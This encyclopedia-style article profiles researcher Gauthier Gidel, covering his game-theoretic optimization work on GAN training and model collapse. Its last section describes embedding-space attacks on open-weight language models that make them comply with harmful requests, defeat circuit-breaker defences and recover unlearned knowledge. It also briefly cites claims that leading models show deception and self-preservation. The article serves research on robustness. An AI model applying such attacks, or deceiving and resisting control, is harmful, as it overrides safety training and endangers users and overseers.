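# Gauthier Gidel: game-theoretic optimization and adversarial attacks on language models

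## Gidel's career and his early work on training as a game (2016–2019)

Gauthier Gidel is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who works on optimization, game theory and machine learning, nearly always with coauthors. He became known in 2018 and 2019 for treating the training of image-generating neural networks as a two-player game and applying a solution method from the 1970s to it. Since 2023 he has also coauthored research on attacks that bypass language models' safety training.

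The two subjects share a piece of mathematics. Most machine learning lowers a single quantity, a loss that measures how badly a model performs. In a min-max problem there are two players, and one of them lowers a quantity that the other raises. Attack and defence have this form. Somebody who attacks a model looks for the input that raises its loss the most, and somebody who defends it adjusts the model so that even the worst input does little damage. Write θ for the model's parameters and δ for the change that the attacker makes to an input x. The defender's problem is then

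min over θ of the average over x of [ max over allowed δ of loss(θ, x + δ) ].

Before he worked on language models, Gidel spent several years in optimization theory studying whether a training procedure settles on a solution to such a problem or circles around it forever.

### Career

Gidel studied mathematics at the École normale supérieure in Paris and took a further master's degree at its sister school in Cachan, according to the *Gauthier Gidel* page of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). He then moved to Montréal for a PhD under Simon Lacoste-Julien. His website lists internships at Sierra, Element AI and DeepMind from those years. He was also a visitor at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. CIFAR, which funds research chairs in AI, appointed him a Canada CIFAR AI Chair in 2020. It describes his field as generative modelling and "multi-objective learning", with alignment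 and adversarial robustness as examples, and credits him with introducing the extragradient method to deep learning.

Gauthier Gidel is a core academic member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. Its page on him listed his rank as assistant professor in November 2026. Mila's list of his recent papers includes convergence proofs and work on attacks, steering language models towards honesty, and why companies release their models openly.

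LawZero's *Gauthier Gidel* page links him to the AI safety non-profit, which the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025. LawZero (2025) said it was founded in response to evidence that leading models were developing dangerous behaviours such as deception and self-preservation. LawZero lists Gidel's university titles but no role for him in its own work. Its *Team* page has similar entries for people at Stanford, the University of Toronto and the UK AI Security Institute, so the listing is weak evidence of what he does at LawZero.

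### Generators, attacks and open weights

A neural network computes its output from an input and a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. To train one, a programmer computes the gradient of the loss, the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. The length of the step depends on a number called the step size or learning rate.

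A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two such networks. The generator turns random noise into, say, an image. The discriminator receives either a real image or a generated one and outputs a probability that it is real. In the original version, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014, both networks act on one quantity:

V = average of log D(real image) + average of log(1 − D(generated image)),

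where D is the discriminator's output. Training changes the discriminator's parameters to raise V and the generator's to lower it. The hope is to reach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of settings at which neither player can do better by changing its own parameters alone. If the discriminator is good and still cannot separate the two kinds of image, the generator has learned to imitate the data.

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong or unwanted output. To attack an image classifier, an attacker can keep the parameters fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and shift every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. The classifier may change its answer even though a person sees no difference. *Challenges for AI Safety in Adversarial Settings*, a talk hosted by the research organization FAR.AI, extends the concern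 to language models with safety training and points out that attacks can happen during pre-training and fine-tuning as well as when a model is in use.

Language models are slightly more complicated because text is not made of continuous quantities. The software first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. The model does all its later computation from these vectors. Developers then add safety training, which further trains the model to refuse harmful requests. If they publish the parameters for anyone to download, the model is open-weight. An attacker can then compute its gradients, change its embeddings directly or train it further without going through a company.

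### From constrained games to GANs

Gidel worked on two-player problems before he worked on GANs. The first two entries in his list of papers, a text in French and a 2016 workshop paper with Tony Jebara and Lacoste-Julien, adapt the Frank–Wolfe algorithm to min-max problems. The algorithm keeps a solution inside a set of constraints by solving a simple linear problem at each step. By 2017 he had coauthored a paper on adversarial losses for generative models, and a paper on momentum with a negative sign followed in 2018.

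GANs produced the most realistic synthetic images of the time, but they were hard to train, and image quality could rise and fall for no visible reason. Researchers mostly responded by changing the loss. The same year, Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) wrote the paper that established his reputation, *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, which kept the existing losses and attributed the problem to how people optimized them. Chavdarova (2019), in a follow-up that Gidel coauthored, recalls that practitioners adopted gradient descent for GANs after its success in minimizing a single function, but it isn't guaranteed to work for two players at once. The 2018 paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2019 and ranked 35th among the submissions, in the top 2.2%, according to Gidel and colleagues' project page.

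Their starting point is a condition that mathematicians had studied for decades, the variational inequality. Collect the parameters of both players into one long vector w. The problem is to find an allowed point w* such that

F(w*)·(w − w*) ≥ 0 for all allowed w.

For a GAN, F(w) consists of the gradient of the generator's loss with respect to the generator's parameters and the gradient of the discriminator's loss with respect to the discriminator's parameters. Each player reduces its loss by moving along its part of −F, so the inequality means that no permitted move away from w* lowers either player's loss to first order.

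If w can take any value, the condition reduces to F(w*) = 0, because otherwise a small move along −F(w*) would make the product negative. Constraints make the inequality necessary. For example, if a single player minimizes f(x) = x over the interval from 0 to 1, the best point is x = 0. The gradient there is 1, not 0, but 1·(x − 0) ≥ 0 holds for every allowed x. GANs had such constraints. The Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), a popular variant, clips the discriminator's parameters to a small range.

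The condition also covers games that have no single V. Goodfellow and colleagues recommended a practical version in which the generator lowers −log D(generated image), because this gives it stronger gradients early in training. The two losses then no longer add up to zero, so the problem is no longer min-max, but F is still well defined. However, the condition is only local. Because the losses of neural networks are not convex, a point that satisfies it need not be an equilibrium, and an equilibrium in the ordinary sense may not exist. Gidel and colleagues assume that one exists and study how to reach it.

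### The game xy

The difficulty appears even in a game with two numbers, where one player chooses x to lower the product xy and the other chooses y to raise it. The solution is x = y = 0. Gidel and colleagues derive this game from a WGAN with a linear generator and a linear discriminator. This makes the objective linear in each player's parameters, and they then reduce it to one parameter per player.

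Here F(x, y) = (y, −x). No single function has this as its gradient, so the players have no common loss to minimize. F is also perpendicular to the line from the solution to the current point, since (x, y)·(y, −x) = 0. Each gradient step therefore follows a tangent to a circle centered on the solution and ends farther from the solution than it started.

With step size η, simultaneous gradient steps are

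x_new = x − ηy, y_new = y + ηx,

and by Pythagoras the squared distance to the solution grows by the factor 1 + η² each time. Let η = 0.1. From the point (1, 0) the players go to (1, 0.1), where the squared distance is 1.01. After 1,000 steps the distance itself has grown by the factor 1.01^500, about 145. A smaller step size slows the spiral without reversing it, because 1 + η² exceeds 1 for every η above zero. Random noise plays no part either, since all the gradients are exact.

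Many programmers updated the two players in turn, so that the second player's update used the first player's new value. For η below 2, this helps by keeping (x, y) at a bounded distance from the equilibrium, but the pair circles it without ever reaching it, because the matrix that maps each pair to the next has determinant 1 and two complex eigenvalues of modulus 1.

### Averaging, extragradient and the cheaper variant

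The simplest remedy in the paper is averaging. The players move as before, but the final answer is the mean of all the points they visited, which lies near the solution if the points circle it. The computer can update a running mean at each step instead of storing the points. For the xy game with alternating updates, Gidel and colleagues prove that the mean's distance from the solution falls in proportion to 1/(ηt) after t steps. From a starting distance of 1, with η = 0.1 and t = 1,000, that distance is on the order of 0.01. Averaging fails with simultaneous updates because the points spiral outward and their mean diverges too.

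Extragradient changes the path itself. Galina Korpelevich published it in 1976, and she traced the idea to Boris Polyak's work of 1963, in which extrapolated "prices" gave a system stability. Each update has two stages:

- Take a trial step from the current point: w_trial = w − ηF(w).
- Compute F at the trial point, go back to w, and step from there: w_new = w − ηF(w_trial).

When there are constraints, the program moves the result of each stage to the nearest allowed point. In *A Variational Inequality Perspective on GANs*, slides that Hugo Berard presented in Montréal in August 2018, Gidel, Berard and colleagues explain the method as looking one step ahead to anticipate the adversary's next move.

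Starting again from (1, 0) with η = 0.1, extragradient first computes the trial point (1, 0.1), where the plain method's step would have ended. There F = (0.1, −1), so the real step goes from (1, 0) to (0.99, 0.1), and the squared distance from the origin falls to 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901. The distance shrinks because the gradient at the trial point leans slightly inward. In general, each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 for every η between 0 and 1. After 1,000 steps the distance is about 0.7% of its starting value, which is no better than averaging. But the shrinkage compounds, so after another 1,000 steps it is about 0.005%, while the bound for averaging has only halved.

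Extragradient works because it approximates the implicit method, which is better but usually takes too much computation. An implicit step uses the gradient at the point where the step will end, w_new = w − ηF(w_new), so each step requires solving an equation for w_new. On the xy game, the implicit step multiplies the squared distance by 1/(1 + η²), which is 0.990099 at η = 0.1. Extragradient multiplies it by 0.990100 without solving an equation. Extragradient only superficially resembles Nesterov's momentum, a standard way of speeding up minimization that also looks ahead. Gidel and colleagues note that Nesterov's method does not converge on this game.

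The same analysis applies when the players choose vectors instead of single numbers and the product becomes xᵀAy for some matrix A. The game then splits into independent copies of the xy game, one for each singular value σ of A, and each copy runs with step size ση. The largest σ limits how large η can safely be, and the copy with the smallest σ converges most slowly.

Extragradient's drawback is cost, for it computes two gradients per update and keeps the result of only one. "Extrapolation from the past" saves the extra computation. The program stores the gradient from the previous trial point and uses it again to make the next trial step, so that each update needs one new gradient:

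w_trial = w − ηF(previous w_trial), then w_new = w − ηF(w_trial).

On the xy game, this saving does not slow progress. If the stored gradient at the start is the one at (1, 0), the squared distance after two updates is 0.9801, against 0.9803 for extragradient. Gidel and colleagues acknowledge that they rediscovered the scheme. Researchers in online learning had published the same update in 2012, and without constraints it coincides with the "optimistic" method that Constantinos Daskalakis and colleagues had already tried on GANs. The paper adds convergence proofs for a wider class of problems and a derivation of the update through variational inequalities.

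Those proofs require F to be monotone, which means that (F(w) − F(w′))·(w − w′) ≥ 0 for any two allowed points. The xy game only just satisfies this, because the product is always zero. GANs built from neural networks violate it, as the paper acknowledges, so the case for using these methods on them has to come from experiments. In a small non-convex example with one parameter per player, some of the methods failed to converge from some starting points, though extragradient did better than the rest.

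### The image experiments

Gidel and colleagues trained GANs on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Almost everyone trained GANs with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step for each parameter using running averages of past gradients and of their squares. Gidel and colleagues therefore built the trial step into Adam, but did not prove that the combination converges. After an extensive search for good settings, they ran each configuration five times, for 500,000 generator updates each time.

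The results are scored in two ways. The inception score uses an existing image classifier to measure how recognizable and varied the generated images are, and higher is better. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The scores below are for the larger of the two network designs, a ResNet trained with a WGAN loss that penalizes steep gradients in the discriminator.

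| Training method | Inception score, last point | Inception score, uniform average | FID, last point | FID, exponential average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, simultaneous updates | 7.51 | 7.68 | 23.74 | 21.89 |
| Adam, five discriminator updates per generator update | 7.57 | 8.01 | 21.65 | 20.69 |
| Adam with extragradient | 7.90 | 8.47 | 19.42 | 16.78 |
| Adam with extrapolation from the past | 7.84 | 8.01 | 19.95 | 17.85 |
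| Optimistic Adam (Daskalakis and colleagues) | 7.98 | 8.18 | 18.88 | 16.91 |

The best published results until then were an inception score of 8.2 and an FID of 21.7. Extragradient with a uniform average beat both, with 8.47 and 18.13. An exponential average, which gives recent points more weight, lowered the FID to 16.78 but gave an inception score of 8.13, just short of the old record. The kind of averaging matters because a uniform average makes the images slightly blurry, and FID is sensitive to blur. For plain simultaneous Adam, uniform averaging worsened the FID from 23.74 to 26.29.

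In this table, extragradient clearly improves on ordinary Adam, but not on Optimistic Adam. Without averaging, Optimistic Adam did slightly better than extragradient on both measures, and with exponential averaging their FIDs differ by less than the spread between runs. Since Optimistic Adam is closely related to extrapolation from the past, the results support look-ahead methods in general better than they support any one of them.

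On a smaller network, the results were more mixed. With clipped parameters, extragradient scored 6.38, simultaneous Adam 6.05, and extrapolation from the past 5.98. The best score overall, 6.51, came from an ordinary method trained with the gradient penalty, Adam with five discriminator updates per generator update, after its points were averaged. Extragradient reached 6.35 with the penalty, but it got to good scores faster because it computed four network updates (two for each player) instead of six. It also tolerated a wider range of learning rates. At a higher learning rate, images from the five-update method got visibly worse, while those from averaged extragradient hardly changed.

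## Whether training converges: game dynamics and models retrained on their own outputs (2018–2026)

Extragradient stops two players from circling by adding a trial step. Another remedy, which takes less computation, is to change the momentum, a setting most training programs already have. In *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics*, Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues (2018) studied the effect of reversing the sign of the momentum.

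### Negative momentum

Momentum adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one:

w_new = w − ηF(w) + β(w − w_previous).

When a program minimizes a single loss, successive steps often point in similar directions, so a large positive momentum coefficient β speeds it up. In a game where the players circle, the previous step points along the circle, so repeating part of it carries them farther out. A negative β subtracts part of the previous step and acts like friction. Researchers training GANs had already been lowering momentum over the years, and some of the most successful papers used none.

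In the xy game with simultaneous updates and η = 0.1, the squared distance to the equilibrium eventually grows by about 9% per step with β = 0.5, compared with 1% without momentum and about 0.15% with β = −0.5. Negative momentum therefore slows the outward spiral but doesn't reverse it. Gidel and colleagues prove that simultaneous updates diverge for any β ≥ −1/16. They also computed the growth rate over a grid of step sizes and momentum values and found no setting that converged.

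Alternating updates do not spiral outward even without momentum. Gidel and colleagues prove that they converge if one player uses β = −1/2, the other uses no momentum, and the step size is small enough. In the xy game with η = 0.1, the squared distance to the equilibrium then shrinks by about 0.2% per step. With extragradient it shrinks by almost 1% per step, so extragradient is faster here even after accounting for the second gradient it computes at each step. Gidel and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that positive momentum makes alternating updates diverge, as it did in every run of a large grid of experiments.

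The team trained GANs with residual networks on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes. They used the original min-max loss, which is notoriously hard to train with, and varied the discriminator's momentum and step size while keeping the generator's momentum at 0.5. Negative discriminator momentum generally gave better images and higher inception scores, which is a good reason to try it. However, the results are weak evidence for the theory behind it, because the team's explanation is that a slower discriminator passes more useful gradients to the generator, and that could help even if rotation were not the problem.

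### How fast the methods converge

All these methods repeatedly apply one map to the parameters. Close to a solution the map is almost linear, so the speed of convergence depends on the eigenvalues of the game's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of F. The real part of an eigenvalue λ measures attraction towards the solution, and the imaginary part measures rotation around it. Near a minimum of a single loss, all the eigenvalues are real, so there is no rotation. The xy game has eigenvalues i and −i, so it has rotation but no attraction.

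One step multiplies the part of the error that belongs to λ by

- 1 − ηλ for the gradient method,
- 1 − ηλ + η²λ² for extragradient,
- 1/(1 + ηλ) for the implicit method.

If all these factors are below 1 in absolute value, the method converges from any nearby starting point. Setting λ = i gives back the growth factors of the xy game. Extragradient's factor is the sum of the first three terms of the series for 1/(1 + ηλ), which is why it stays close to the implicit method.

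Azizian, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2019), in *A Tight and Unified Analysis of Gradient-Based Methods*, used these factors to improve guarantees for games that combine attraction and rotation. Earlier proofs had treated strong attraction and pure rotation separately and gave poor guarantees in between. In the game εx²/2 + xy − εy²/2 with ε = 0.01, whose eigenvalues are ε + i and ε − i, an analysis based on attraction alone guarantees that extragradient reduces the squared distance to the solution by about 0.25% per step. The new analysis adds a term for rotation and raises the guaranteed reduction to about 1.8%. The gradient method, even with its best step size, achieves only 0.01%. In ordinary convex minimization, the two methods perform about equally well.

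Azizian and colleagues also proved lower bounds showing that no method that uses only the latest point and a fixed number of gradients per step improves on extragradient by more than a constant factor, so adding a second or third trial step helps little. The bounds don't cover methods with momentum, which also use the previous point.

These rates assume that the game has some attraction, or at least that F grows steadily with distance from the solution. Gorbunov, Loizou and Gidel (2021), in *Extragradient Method*, dropped that assumption. They require only that F is monotone and L-Lipschitz, meaning that F changes by at most L times the distance between two points, and that there are no constraints. With step size η ≤ 1/(√2·L), they prove that after K steps

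‖F(w_K)‖² ≤ ‖w_0 − w*‖² / (η²(1 − L²η²)(K + 1)).

At the largest permitted step size, the right-hand side is 4L²‖w_0 − w*‖²/(K + 1). If L and the starting distance are both 1, 399 steps guarantee a squared gradient norm of at most 0.01. The bound is on the size of the gradients, which can be small in a very flat game even when the players are still far from the solution.

Researchers already knew that the best point visited so far satisfied an O(1/K) bound, and that the average did too by another measure. Gorbunov and colleagues proved the bound for the last point without assuming that the Jacobian varies smoothly, as the only earlier last-point result of this kind had. They found the proof by numerically searching for the monotone game on which extragradient does worst, then using the solution to identify which inequalities to combine. The key step is showing that ‖F‖ never increases from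 one update to the next.

Extragradient is not the fastest possible method for this class of games, whose lower bound is O(1/K²). Several methods reach it with an anchor, a pull back towards the starting point that weakens over time. Sohrabi, You and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated and Stable Convergence with Anchored Generalized Optimistic Method*, a paper Gidel coauthored, combine the anchor with extrapolation from the past:

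w_trial = βw_0 + (1 − β)w − γF(previous w_trial),
w_new = βw_0 + (1 − β)w − ηF(w_trial).

Here β = 2/(k + 6) at step k, so the pull starts at a third and falls to 2% by step 94. The anchor adds a positive number to the real part of every eigenvalue, which gives the game an attraction it lacked, and this effect fades before it can bias the answer. The bound is 264L²‖w_0 − w*‖²/(k + 6)². Because of the large constant, it becomes better than extragradient's bound only after about 55 steps.

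Real training computes gradients from small random samples of the data, and the resulting noise can make both extragradient and its one-gradient variant fail. For this case, Sohrabi and colleagues drop the look-ahead and keep only the anchor. They prove an O(1/√k) bound for the last point with one sample per step, even when the noise grows with the gradient. Other methods have better rates, but they need ever larger samples or periodic recalculations over many samples. On a noisy xy game, the anchored method's squared gradient norm after 1,000 gradients was almost ten times smaller than any competitor's. One competitor used negative momentum, which pulls back towards the previous point instead of the first one. Sohrabi and colleagues tested the method on problems with a handful of variables and leave adversarial training at scale for later. ChatGPT found a sign error that invalidated an earlier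 version of the proof and proposed the strategy that replaced it.

In *Last-Iterate Convergence of Anchored Gradient Descent*, Cai and Zheng (2026) extended the anchor-only method to problems with constraints and proved that its last point converges there too. Anchoring alone can therefore stop the circling, as looking ahead does.

Every guarantee since Gorbunov's assumes that F is monotone, and a neural network's parameters generally violate this. D'Orazio, Vucetic and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Hidden Monotone Variational Inequalities with Surrogate Losses*, again with Gidel, get around the problem by looking at outputs. A loss that is badly behaved as a function of the parameters θ is often well behaved as a function of the network's outputs g(θ). Their method computes the step that the outputs ought to take, and then trains the network to produce the result, by minimizing

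½‖g(θ) − [g(θ_t) − ηF(g(θ_t))]‖².

This is ordinary regression, so any standard optimizer can do it, but a game requires a more accurate solution than smooth minimization does. Suppose each round leaves a fraction α² of the avoidable regression loss. Any α below 1 is enough for smooth minimization. For games, D'Orazio and colleagues prove convergence when α is below μ/L, where μ measures the attraction. They also construct a game in which training diverges at α = 1/√2, which equals μ/L for that game.

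Their experiments covered two small games and the prediction of future rewards for simulated walking robots, where the method needed less data and time than the standard algorithm. In a version of matching pennies, 10 regression steps per round converged faster than 100, so more accuracy was not always better. The theory still assumes that the set of outputs the network can produce is convex, which holds for linear models and for networks large enough to fit any data. They did not test the method on GANs.

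### Where trained GANs end up

Gidel's group had examined early on whether any of this describes a real GAN. In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) trained GANs with two different losses on a toy dataset, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, then examined the points where training ended.

They measured rotation by computing the largest eigenvalues of the Jacobian at the final point and by tracking the angle between F and the straight line from the initial parameters to the final ones. The angle flips abruptly at the end of the line under pure attraction, while its cosine has a bump there under pure rotation. All the GANs had a bump and eigenvalues with large imaginary parts, so the rotation in the xy game also occurs in networks of realistic size.

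The second finding fits the theory less well. Most of the final points were stable, meaning that the joint dynamics pulled nearby parameters back, but they were not local Nash equilibria. The generator was always at a saddle point of its own loss, where moving in some directions still lowers it. In the CIFAR-10 model with the more common loss, the discriminator was also at a saddle point. Only the eigenvalues largest in magnitude were computed, but one clearly negative eigenvalue is enough to rule out a minimum.

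A point like this can be stable because the other player reacts. If the generator starts to move downhill, the discriminator changes, and the direction that led down now leads up. Berard and colleagues compare it to a ball on a saddle that rotates fast enough to keep the ball from rolling off. This cannot happen in a monotone game, where every point with F = 0 is an equilibrium. The convergence proofs are therefore right about what makes GANs hard to train, but these GANs did not reach the equilibria that the proofs describe. They still produced good images, and Berard and colleagues doubt that a GAN needs to find a Nash equilibrium.

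### Models retrained on their own outputs

From 2023, Gidel and his coauthors also studied whether training converges across successive generations of generative models. Developers train these models on data from the web, people post the models' outputs online, and later models train on those outputs too. Each generation's parameters are a function of the previous generation's, so retraining is again a repeated map that may or may not converge.

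Shumailov and colleagues and Alemohammad and colleagues had reported that a model trained repeatedly on its own outputs degrades, which became known as model collapse. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) confirms this for a loop without real data and shows how fast it happens. Its simplest model is a bell curve. Each round draws samples from the current curve and fits a new curve to them. The fitted standard deviation is slightly too small on average, and the next round starts from the smaller value. Larger samples delay the collapse but don't prevent it. After 100 rounds, the standard deviation falls on average to about 6% of its original value with 10 samples per round, and to about 97.5% with 1,000.

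Including real data in each round shrinks errors that would otherwise go uncorrected. Suppose each round trains on the original real data plus r generated examples for each real one. If the real mean is 0 and the current curve's mean is m, the next mean is rm/(1 + r), apart from sampling noise. With equal amounts of real and generated data, the error therefore halves each round.

Bertrand and colleagues prove a general version for models fitted by maximum likelihood. Retraining is stable near the best achievable model if

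r(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2.

Here ε is the distance between the real distribution and the closest one that the model can represent, α measures how sharply the likelihood peaks at the best parameters, and L limits how much that curvature varies between examples. The condition requires a larger share of real data for a poorer model, and more than two thirds even for a perfect one. It is sufficient but not necessary, since the error in the bell curve's mean shrinks for every finite r. The result is local, so the first model must already be well trained. With finite datasets, the parameters stay near the best ones with high probability instead of converging to them exactly.

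The experiments used diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and related models called normalizing flows. The clearest comparison is on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs. When a diffusion model was retrained only on faces it had generated, its images visibly deteriorated. When the training data was half real and half generated, image quality stayed close to that of a model retrained only on real photographs. This mix corresponds to r = 1, which is outside the proven condition, so the condition is probably stricter than necessary here.

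Generated data on the web therefore cause collapse only if the share of real data falls too far. Bertrand and colleagues point out that web-scale datasets already contain generated images and that these are difficult to detect, which makes the share hard for a developer to check. Bertrand and colleagues' loop also keeps the original data in every round, which a developer who collects a new dataset from the web each time may not do.

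### What happens when people choose the outputs

People usually publish only the model outputs they like, such as one of several versions from an image generator. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) prove that retraining on such selected outputs optimizes for the preferences of the people who selected them, even if nobody writes those preferences down or trains a separate model to predict them.

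Retraining a model on the images people choose can nearly eliminate the less popular kind, even when the preference is mild. Suppose that a model produces two kinds of image in equal numbers, and that people see random pairs and pick the first kind 60% of the time when the two differ. If each new model copies the chosen images exactly, the first kind's share rises from 50% to 55% after one round, 89% after ten, and almost 99% after twenty. Kinds that people like equally well can survive together.

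If half of each training set is real data with equal shares of each kind, the first kind settles at about 55% instead. Real data protect diversity here too, but they also limit how far the model can follow people's preferences.

Both loops can lose diversity, but for different reasons. Without selection, sampling error reduces variety with no benefit. Selection also narrows the range of images, but it improves them by the selectors' own standard. Calling both "collapse" obscures this difference, and a measure of average quality would not detect the loss caused by selection.

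Later work looked at who does the selecting. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) studies people whose preferences differ. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) studies malicious selectors. In its CIFAR-10 experiments with honest selection, the model produced more and more airplanes, the class with the highest preference score. The researchers then corrupted the selection, at random or with a gradient-based attack, and mixed in varying amounts of real data. The real data pulled the generated images back towards the real distribution, but a limited amount did not protect the model from the attack.

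## Attacks on image classifiers and open-weight language models (2020–2026)

Most of Gidel's work on attacks concerns people who alter only the input to a finished model, rather than corrupting its training data as the malicious selectors did. Gradient attacks on image classifiers require the classifier's parameters. In *Adversarial Example Games*, Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker without access to those parameters who also cannot submit a test image to the classifier.

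### A game against unseen classifiers

This attacker knows only a class F of classifiers that contains the target, such as all networks of one architecture, and has some data similar to the target's training set. The attacker trains two networks: a stand-in classifier f from F, and a generator g that takes an image x, its true label y and random noise z and outputs an altered image. No pixel may change by more than ε. The networks play the game

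max over g of min over f in F of the average of loss(f(g(x, y, z)), y).

Unlike a GAN's discriminator, f does ordinary classification, on images that the generator has altered to make that hard.

In the defender's problem, the defender moves first and the attacker responds with the worst input. Here the attacker moves first, because it must choose a generator before facing the target. Suppose the lowest average loss of any classifier in F on the generator's images is 2. The target is in F, so its average loss on those images is at least 2. Earlier attacks on unseen classifiers worked in experiments but had no such guarantee. The guarantee is weaker when the attacker knows less about the target, because F is then larger and may contain a classifier with a lower loss.

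Bose and colleagues prove that the game has an equilibrium by replacing the generator with the distribution of altered images it produces. The average loss is linear in this distribution and convex in the classifier's outputs, so the max and the min can be swapped by a standard minimax theorem. The theorem requires F to be convex, meaning that the average of any two classifiers in F is also in F. This holds for linear classifiers on fixed features and for the set of all functions, but not for neural networks of a fixed architecture, because a single network of the same size generally cannot compute the average of two others. As with GANs, there is no proof that gradient training reaches the equilibrium.

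In the solution for linear classifiers with two classes, the generator shifts each coordinate of an input by ε against the sign of its weight. If the weights are (2, −1) and ε = 0.1, an example of the positive class moves by (−0.1, 0.1) and its score falls by 0.3. All examples of a class move by the same amount, which brings the averages of the two classes closer together.

The experiments used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and the team trained both networks with the extragradient version of Adam from Gidel's work on GANs. When the attacker knew the target's architecture but not its training images, the attack succeeded on 87.0% of CIFAR-10 images, against 84.0% for the best of four earlier methods. On digits, it only tied with the best earlier method, at 89.5%. The gains were larger when the attacker had the training images but not the architecture. Attacks developed on VGG-16 produced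 error rates of 85% to 98% on five architectures, including VGG-16 itself, compared with 59% to 65% for the best earlier method.

One public CIFAR-10 classifier was much more resistant. It had undergone adversarial training, in which a model is trained on attacks computed against it as it learns. Its error rate rose only from 12.9% to 21.6%, though no earlier method had raised it above 17.2%. Bose and colleagues did not test larger images, where they expect the difficulty of training two opposed networks to be an obstacle.

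### Stating the threat model

Researchers proposed many defences for image classifiers in the decade before 2023, and later work broke most of them, often with standard attacks that already existed when the defence came out. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, a paper subtitled *Old and New Threats* that Gidel coauthored, warned that research on language models was about to repeat this. An overrated defence misleads other researchers, and it is dangerous if a company relies on it. They asked for every evaluation to state its threat model in six respects:

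- the system prompt, meaning the developer's standing instructions to the model: tailored to stop the attack, standard, or absent;
- the input prompt: whether the attacker can only add to a fixed text or can change all of it;
- the input modalities: text alone, or also images and audio;
- the target: one exact response, a behaviour related to a given request, or any unwanted output;
- the token budget: how many tokens the attacker may change, if there is a limit;
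- the attack stage: the text itself or its embeddings.

Schwinn and colleagues recommend placing as few restrictions on the attacker as possible, because a defence tested against a narrow threat model is more likely to fail under a broader one. They showed this by relaxing one assumption about the attacker in a recent defence with a certified guarantee, which then failed. The guarantee still held for attackers who met the assumption, but it did not cover any others.

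### Attacking the embeddings

Most research at the time dealt with text-based attacks, since text is all that a closed model such as ChatGPT accepts from its users. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024), again coauthored by Gidel, studies attackers who have the model's weights. Without changing the weights, the attack adjusts a few embedding vectors placed after the request until the model is likely to begin its answer by agreeing, because a model that begins this way tends to continue complying.

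Vectors are easier to search than text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 strings of 20 tokens. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but replacing one token with another is never a small change, so the attacker can only use the gradient to pick candidates to try. Because vectors are continuous, the attacker can move all of them slightly in the direction the gradient gives and repeat, as in ordinary training. The attacker also has more freedom than in the image game, where a limit such as ε keeps an altered picture looking normal to people. Nobody has to read the vectors, so they can move any distance and need not correspond to words.

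Only someone who holds the model's weights can run this attack. A company that sells access to a closed model takes in text and looks up the embeddings on its own computers, so customers can't insert vectors or compute gradients. Vectors found on one model don't work on another, because each model has its own embedding space. The attack also failed when the vectors were replaced with the nearest real tokens. However, it could produce text attacks indirectly. Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, normally refused to write text attacks, but those it wrote while under attack succeeded 43.6% of the time.

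Schwinn and colleagues tested whether one attack works on new requests by computing a single set of vectors on half of the standard requests in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing models, and trying it on the other half. The attack succeeded in 91.6% of cases on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning the same model to remove its safety training succeeded in 88.8% and took more memory and more steps. The difference in success is small, so needing less memory and fewer steps is the better argument that the attack matters. The attack also succeeded in 97.5% and 96.25% of cases against two models whose developers had trained them with "circuit breaking", a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful content.

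A separate judge model classified the answers as harmful or harmless but did not check whether they were correct, so some successes may be fluent nonsense. In an earlier preprint, Schwinn and colleagues had reported a 93.6% success rate for the attack, but they used a different set of requests and a cruder test that searched the answers for stock refusal phrases. Nearly all the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The team also attacked a 70-billion-parameter model and succeeded on every request, but for that model they fitted the vectors to each request separately, which is easier.

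### Knowledge that survives unlearning

Refusal training teaches a model not to share certain knowledge but leaves that knowledge in place. Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from the model. A developer might use it to delete somebody's personal data or instructions for making a weapon. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn and colleagues tested their attack on a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They prepared 55 questions with short answers and kept the answers out of the attack's objective.

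| Model and method | Correct answers | Attempts per question |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, asked directly | 34.5% | 1 |
| Unlearned model, asked directly | 3.6% | 1 |
| Unlearned model, random sampling of answers | 27.8% | 100 |
| Unlearned model, best embedding attack | 30.9% | 20 |

The first, second and last rows correspond to 19, 2 and 17 questions. The comparison that makes the attack's recovery look almost complete is uneven, because it counts a question as answered if the right answer appears in any of 20 attempts. Schwinn and colleagues defend this method by arguing that sensitive information should not come out on any attempt. That is a reasonable standard for secrecy, but it makes 30.9% a poor measure of how much the model remembers relative to the original. Repeated sampling did nearly as well without changing the embeddings, so making many attempts alone accounts for much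 of the recovery. The best attack also read answers from the model's intermediate layers. The preprint reports 25.5% when only the final layer is used.

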